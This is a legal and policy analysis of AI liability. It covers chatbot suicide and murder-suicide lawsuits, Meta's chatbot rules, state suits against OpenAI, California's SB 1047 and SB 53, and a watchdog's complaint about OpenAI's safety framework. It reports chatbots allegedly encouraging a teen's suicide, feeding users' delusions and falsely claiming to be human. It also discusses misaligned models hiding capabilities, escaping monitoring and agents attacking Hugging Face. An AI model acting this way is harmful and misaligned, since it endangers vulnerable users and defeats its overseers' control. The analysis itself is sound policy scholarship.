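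In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by arguing that Adam had broken its terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way that OpenAI had programmed it to act. Misuse looks like a weak defence to negligence here, because a company is generally responsible for misuse it could foresee, and OpenAI's ban on such requests suggests that it expected some users to make them. OpenAI also invoked Section 230.

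OpenAI's argument about causation is more serious. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people close to him had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made his depression worse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) also reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The logs are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either side's account of them. If the number is right, the family can use it too, because it suggests that the software repeatedly detected the danger and kept the conversation going.

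Like Sarah in the ambulance, Adam was already in danger before the defendant did anything. His parents must show that he would probably have lived without ChatGPT's alleged encouragement. They also face an old rule that suicide, as a deliberate act, breaks the chain of causation. Courts make exceptions, such as when a hospital had the patient in its care or when the defendant's conduct produced an impulse that the person could not control.

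In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's highest court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has no greater duty. The Raines' best reply is that the counsellors were accused of failing to stop a suicide, while ChatGPT allegedly helped with one. That distinction depends largely on jurors rejecting OpenAI's reading of the chat logs.

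In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and put them on hold until another judge took charge. OpenAI had supported the plan and the Raines had opposed it. Coordination spares claimants from fighting separately over the same internal records, but the Raines may have to wait longer for a trial. After a hearing in July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No trial date for the Raines appears to have been announced.

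### When a user harms somebody else

Causation becomes more complicated when the chatbot's user kills another person. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank that manages her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued separately in federal court. According to the complaints, ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him.

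OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit, arguing that it duplicated the first, but he refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), he reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. A jury could therefore find that ChatGPT contributed to one death but not the other. Seeborg did not rule on whether it contributed to either.

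Victims of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured six, have also sued OpenAI. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns, media coverage of shootings and when the student union was busiest. OpenAI replied that nobody is liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

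The argument about factual information is persuasive when anyone could find the information, such as opening hours or when a student union is busy. It is much less persuasive when applied to delusions. The Soelberg suits allege that ChatGPT helped create his motive for the killing, which is not a fact he could have looked up elsewhere.

A court can also step in before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman asked a California court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT. She said he had used it to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. OpenAI had already suspended it, so the order required almost nothing new from the company. Few potential victims will know in advance which user threatens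 them, so few could seek such an order.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

A company's internal documents can show what it could foresee. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of rules on what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. One rule allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages allowing such conversations mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

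If such a conversation harmed a child, Meta would struggle to persuade a jury that nobody at the company had considered the possibility. The rule would also help prove breach, because it would show that staff had considered the conduct and permitted it. It would be less useful in a suicide case, where Meta could argue that a rule about romance did not make self-harm foreseeable. It would also not be evidence of what OpenAI or Character Technologies knew.

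Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties who fell on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. Meta's guidelines did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people. This omission might help show that Meta was careless, but his family would still have to link it to his fall.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta the day after the report, and 44 attorneys general warned AI companies by letter later that month about harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. The agency was using its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In Senate testimony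 that month, Garcia (2025) warned that chatbots' memory captures a psychiatric profile of children.

### Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office contains ten counts, nine of which also name Altman. The first four counts rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

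In its negligence counts, Florida says that OpenAI took on a duty of care when it chose to offer ChatGPT in the state, and breached that duty by failing to design a safe product, test it adequately or warn of its risks. In one count, the state also claims that OpenAI owed a heightened duty to Florida itself because the dangers were so great. Florida would have to prove that the breach caused deaths and injuries, including those from crimes that other people committed. OpenAI denies responsibility for the university shooting.

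The consumer-protection counts avoid most of that difficulty. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. Florida cites OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". If that assurance was misleading, the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular suicide. The fines depend on whether the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, a standard close to foreseeability in negligence. On this point Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 warning that GPT-4 might respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes.

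In Florida, each wilful violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. In New Mexico, where the limit is $5,000, a jury found 75,000 violations in a case against Meta over its social media and imposed a penalty of $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (2026). The same number of violations at Florida's limit would come to $750 million. A Florida court would first have to decide what counts as a single violation, which might be an advertisement, a user or a conversation.

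A public nuisance is something that harms public health or annoys the community, and a court can order whoever caused it to fix it. New Mexico won a further $567 million from Meta on this basis. Florida's nuisance claim is much broader than a claim over one death. The complaint covers the shootings and suicides as well as tax errors, invented legal citations and a supposed decline in students' ability to think. Much of it relies on press reports, and many of the examples come from outside Florida. This material may help show that OpenAI knew of a problem, but the state will need better evidence of harm to its own residents.

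To hold Altman liable, Florida has to show that he took part in the wrongdoing himself, not just that he runs the company. It therefore alleges that he chose which features went into ChatGPT and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. OpenAI allegedly cut months of testing to one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google release. Florida took some of these details from former employees' public statements. Altman has reserved the right to argue that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over him because he lives in California.

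The parties spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July because one of the consumer-protection counts relies on federal rules that require a parent's consent before a company collects data from children under 13. Florida answered that it was suing only under state law and accused OpenAI of seeking delay. In September the federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

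Florida wants damages, fines and a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or collecting young children's data without consent. On 28 September it also asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would require OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, prevent the software from prolonging conversations, and stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The court appears not to have ruled on the injunction by late October.

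Florida is no longer the only state suing OpenAI. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. Like Florida, they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. OpenAI may therefore have to answer the same accusation in several state courts at once, and a settlement with one bereaved family would not end any of those cases.

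## California's move from a duty of care to a duty to follow a published plan

The states suing OpenAI rely mostly on consumer-protection and negligence rules that are much older than ChatGPT. California's legislature has passed two bills aimed specifically at frontier developers, both at the urging of state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required these developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

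### SB 1047 and reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Before release, the developer would have had to assess that risk and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it in-house for much beyond training and evaluation.

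Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The new duty that Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise resembles this last category, but would apply to much smaller harms.

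Ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mattered mainly because it would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. Fines would have been available only if the violation caused injury or loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

A court deciding whether a developer had been careful would have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely it followed the protocol, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. It would also have compared the protocol with those of other developers whose models were similarly powerful. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not have escaped liability just by being as lax as its competitors.

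Supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that models could not yet do such damage but might within a couple of years, so developers should start taking narrow precautions. OpenAI's June 2026 report on its own model showed that they were right about the timing, at least for biology.

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Some of the dispute came from misreadings of the text, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out. The shutdown requirement, for instance, applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so a company that published its model's weights did not need to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded. But the company still had reason to complain, because its duty of care extended to copies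 that strangers had cheaply modified.

A more general objection is that "reasonable care" gives developers too little guidance. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI systems, argues that judges and jurors without technical expertise decide what was reasonable only after an injury. By the time they rule, the field may have changed too much for the verdict to show developers what to do next. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that nobody agrees on who should set the standard. SB 1047 would have eased the timing problem by letting the state go to court before an injury, but a judge would still have had to decide how much testing for dangerous biological knowledge is enough.

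Newsom (2024) gave other reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller, specialised ones could become just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", even when no one was using the model in a high-risk setting. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

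Newsom was partly right about size. State officials could have changed the computing threshold each year, but the $100 million cost minimum would have changed only with inflation. The bill would not have covered a cheaper model, however dangerous it was. His point about basic functions is weaker. A model that drafts emails for most of its users may help one of them design a pathogen, and that user is unlikely to disclose that the use is high-risk. The law that Newsom signed a year later also uses computing power to determine which models it covers.

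### SB 53 and the published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

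A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models in-house.

The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evaded human control. Larkfield's promise about its dosage test would fall outside the act, even if bad answers poisoned hundreds of people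 in separate incidents. So would a promise about how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. These give officials some information about systems the public never sees, but the company writes the summaries itself.

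The act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A court may therefore still have to decide whether a statement was reasonable, which is much easier than judging a model.

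SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but it defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it.

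Members of the public can also report incidents, which gives watchdog groups a formal channel. Officials must review reports from developers, but may choose whether to review those from the public.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, and only large developers can be made to pay them. Watchdog groups can therefore only complain to the attorney general, as The Midas Project has done about OpenAI.

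| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| Who decides how much care is enough | A court | The developer |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
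| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

### Easier to enforce, easier to satisfy

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside experts four weeks to test whether each new model could help people misuse pathogens, but gives them only one. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that skipping the other three weeks was unreasonable, given the risk of mass casualties, and the two sides would have called experts who disagreed. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show little more than that the developer promised four weeks and gave one, and doesn't have to find a victim or prove that longer testing would have changed anything.

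But the developer could have originally promised one week, or "adequate time". SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for that approach. Vague promises are harder to break, so a cautious lawyer will want to remove the numbers. A developer can also weaken its framework later. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so outsiders may learn of the change only afterward.

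SB 53 mentions due care only in its opening findings, which impose no duty. There, the California Legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The act itself does not stop a company from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous if the company's framework allows the release.

The fine is also small. A company that had promised the $2 million safeguard from the earlier example could skip it and pay $1 million, unless a court counted more than one violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that qualifies as large. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train would have been about $10 million.

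Breaking a published promise could cost a developer more in a private lawsuit than under SB 53, because the law's $1 million limit doesn't apply to damages. SB 53 leaves other law in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The developer would also struggle to argue that a precaution it had promised was too burdensome. Unfortunately, this risk gives developers another reason to promise less.

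The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 therefore changed their practice less than SB 1047 would have, but it turned their existing promises into legal duties, which is a gain as long as the promises remain specific.

### Other ways to write the duty

The European Union gives companies less freedom than California does to decide what their safety plans contain. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares SB 53 with the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 requires companies to describe their security, while the Code requires them to protect against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release. OpenAI, Anthropic,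 Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has declined and must show compliance another way.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is close to SB 53. According to Kodama and Chen, it differs mainly in requiring more detailed frameworks and in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. The original bill was much closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would align it with SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

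Illinois SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, adds yearly independent audits, which California included in SB 1047 but left out of SB 53. An auditor with access to internal records can discover a broken promise that outsiders would otherwise learn about only if an employee reported it. But if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass every year.

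California's SB 813 began as an attempt to settle in advance what counts as enough care. According to AI Frontiers, the version proposed in 2025 would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards, even if no law had adopted them. Such a safe harbour would address Fathom's complaint about uncertainty, but if the standard proves too weak, an injured person may lose her claim even though the developer could easily have done more. It also makes the independence of the private assessors much more important. As introduced, another California bill, AB 1405, would have addressed that problem by having AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of their misconduct.

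Colorado's 2024 AI law combined a duty of care with a list of tasks. It addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe, and it covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination by those systems. If a developer completed the documentation and disclosures listed in the law, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. This gave companies more certainty than SB 1047 without letting them write their own obligations. The duty was to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026.

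Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a developer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a question American courts have not settled. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property or data if a defect caused it. The directive also addresses the circular problem that Cen and colleagues found in American cases. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. But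 the directive does not cover a model that a developer runs only in-house, because that model is not on the market. Ramakrishnan sees the same gap in American products liability.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the system's behavior. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. For losses outside the product directive, such as purely financial ones, claimants still depend on each country's rules about fault and proof.

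### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress can displace state law (pre-emption), and SB 53 states that it gives way to federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium would not have replaced the state safety duties with federal ones.

A more serious offer came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws would have stayed in force, so the bill probably would not have blocked the Raines' negligence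 claim or Florida's consumer-protection claims.

In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Two software-industry associations backed the draft. The AFL-CIO, the country's main trade union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the pre-emption clause.

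The draft was then split into 11 bills, and the one containing the safety rules was introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would adopt SB 53's duty to publish a framework and comply with it, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for its contents. An independent auditor would check every year whether the company had followed it. The bill would also cover developers with only $50 million of revenue if they had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, whereas SB 53 treats a well-funded laboratory with few customers as a small one. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

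The largest developers would also need a licensed private body to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Learned Hand's weighing of costs and benefits, with experts in place of a jury. The assessors would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be too dangerous.

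Trahan's office acknowledged that the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). When they introduced the bill, Obernolte and Trahan said they wanted a single national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). State attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the reports that developers and assessors file, but their states would lose the power to set stricter rules on the same subjects.

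The usual argument for one standard, that developers sell the same model everywhere and small companies cannot afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules, is persuasive for AI regulation in general but less so for frontier safety laws. SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day one. The stronger argument for the bill is that its requirements would apply nationwide and are stricter than SB 53's in several respects. But federal officials might set weak minimum requirements, and no state could then make up for them.

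Trahan has since moved away from a uniform standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

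In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill has not passed by early January, it will lapse with the current Congress, and Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which favours her version. But they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so she may still need Republican support.

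## The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI and the subpoena it received

The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The group had no inside information and no power to sue. Its staff had compared OpenAI's safety framework with the report the company published alongside a new coding model, and they argued that OpenAI had left out safeguards it had promised. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. A few months earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed the group for its messages and documents about the company's restructuring.

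### A watchdog with one full-time employee

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in 2024 after working for The Humane League, an animal-welfare charity. In a funding appeal that year, the group reported that he was its only full-time employee and that it had so far relied on volunteers and less than $25,000. He hoped to raise another $119,000 to keep it going until mid-2025. The group has since added staff, including a vice president, Brittney Gallagher.

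Johnston planned to single out the AI companies with the weakest safety practices and press them to catch up with the rest of the industry. He was encouraged by the campaigns against genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which had held back both technologies even though companies stood to profit greatly from them. One early campaign called on an AI coding start-up to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The start-up responded with an acceptable use policy, which restricts what customers may do with a product but involves no testing. Johnston admitted that the campaign had not yet been strong enough.

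OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it wanted to turn the business that the nonprofit controlled into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The Midas Project had already helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its original mission. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the group then set out its concerns about the restructuring in an open letter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the plan, so this time there were officials who could act on the group's complaints. The campaign did not stop the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025.

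### What OpenAI promised for a "high" cyber model

The February 2026 dispute is about a few lines in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, "high" and "critical", for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model counts as "high" for cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets.

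The framework calls for tighter security for such a model and safeguards against misuse by customers. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, perhaps by hiding what it can do. The worry is that a model with strong hacking skills could get around the software that confines and monitors it, and OpenAI would then lose track of its other dangers.

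OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the company's first model to pass the thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, which cover competition puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. Fortune (2026) reported Sam Altman's announcement that it was OpenAI's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out and would treat the model as "high". Because OpenAI also called the safeguards for that rating a necessary precaution, its uncertainty does little to excuse it from applying them.

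Most of the safeguards in the system card protect against misuse by customers. OpenAI screens conversations for signs of hacking, restricts suspicious accounts and makes some users verify their identity. For its own staff's use of the model, it relied on a monitoring system that reviewed the model's activity afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this system could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would require. The Midas Project could therefore take its most useful evidence from what OpenAI had published.

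In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal use of a "high" cyber model required these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

### Two readings of the same table

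Three passages in the framework bear on the question. The table sets each beside the two readings.

| Passage in the framework | If the "high" rating is enough | If the model must also be autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards for a "high" cyber model include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | Large-scale internal use is the only further condition | This entry depends on the risk described beside it |
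| The risks of such a model include escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | This explains why the safeguard exists | This limits when the safeguard applies |
| A separate list of capabilities under study calls for a misalignment report if an autonomous model is "high" in any area | This extends the precaution to other areas, such as biology | This confirms that autonomy is the trigger |

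The Midas Project's reading, in which the rating is enough, is the more natural one. The entry on safeguards already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. The last passage, on autonomy, also counts against OpenAI because it already covers a "high" cyber model that is autonomous. If autonomy were always necessary, the separate cybersecurity entry would add little. It would still add a stricter requirement, since it requires safeguards that meet a set standard, while the passage on autonomy describes only a "potential response" and calls for a report.

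OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The company chooses safeguards by working out how a harm could come about, and a model that soon gets stuck without human help is less likely to escape. An outside analyst had also noticed the ambiguity long before the dispute. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a generally scathing review from 2025, concluded that a "high" cyber rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that this was "not clear". Such a harsh critic had no reason to invent a doubt that helps OpenAI, so the ambiguity was real. But the company had almost ten months to remove it before the release.

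OpenAI has a weaker case on the facts. Even on its own reading, someone had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson said that the model had shown no such capability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench.

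The framework also lists a lack of autonomy as one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. The promise can therefore also be read to mean that the safeguards requirement always applies to a "high" cyber model used widely inside the company, and that OpenAI can meet it by demonstrating that the model is not autonomous. On this reading, OpenAI may have been right about the model but still have skipped the formal demonstration the framework required.

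The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. This is a fair reason for doubt but not proof, because a model could be the best of those tested and still be unable to run a cyberattack by itself.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which helped draft SB 53, also found the wording clear. He complained that OpenAI should have admitted departing from its framework, or changed the framework before the release, instead of calling the text ambiguous. His point about timing is hard to rebut, because SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks and OpenAI could have added the missing condition with one sentence. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

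If the case reached a court, the ambiguity could help either side. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote its framework. But a framework is not a contract, and judges are reluctant to fine anyone under a rule whose meaning was uncertain. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public about its compliance, but it would not obviously excuse a failure to comply.

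### What the attorney general has done

The Midas Project had to leave the question to the attorney general, who does not have to explain a decision not to pursue a complaint. When Nolan asked about the complaint, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

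In September the group made a second set of allegations. By then OpenAI had published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts risks into tiers under four headings: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on *Fortune*'s coverage, the tier is supposed to determine which safeguards a model gets, but the Midas Project could not find any tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

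OpenAI again said that it complied with the law and that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. It describes that framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, which matters even more after the Hugging Face attack.

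This complaint depends less on interpretation than the first one, because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it has to explain why they were missing from the risk summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. OpenAI might say that a summary can give the evidence without the label, which would be a reasonable defence for cybersecurity, where it published a "critical" rating for Astra, but a weaker one for loss of control, where it published no rating.

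Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but on different grounds. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. His office alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over more than two days, and that it was one of at least 80 such incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the state was singling it out for a problem found at every major laboratory. No court has yet tested the allegations.

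SB 53 was written for companies like OpenAI, but Bonta's office says the lawsuit rests on older and broader laws. SB 53's small fines and narrow definition of incidents probably explain part of that choice. The unfair-practices law would have been of little use to the Midas Project, because since 2004 California has allowed private claimants to sue under it only if they have lost money or property.

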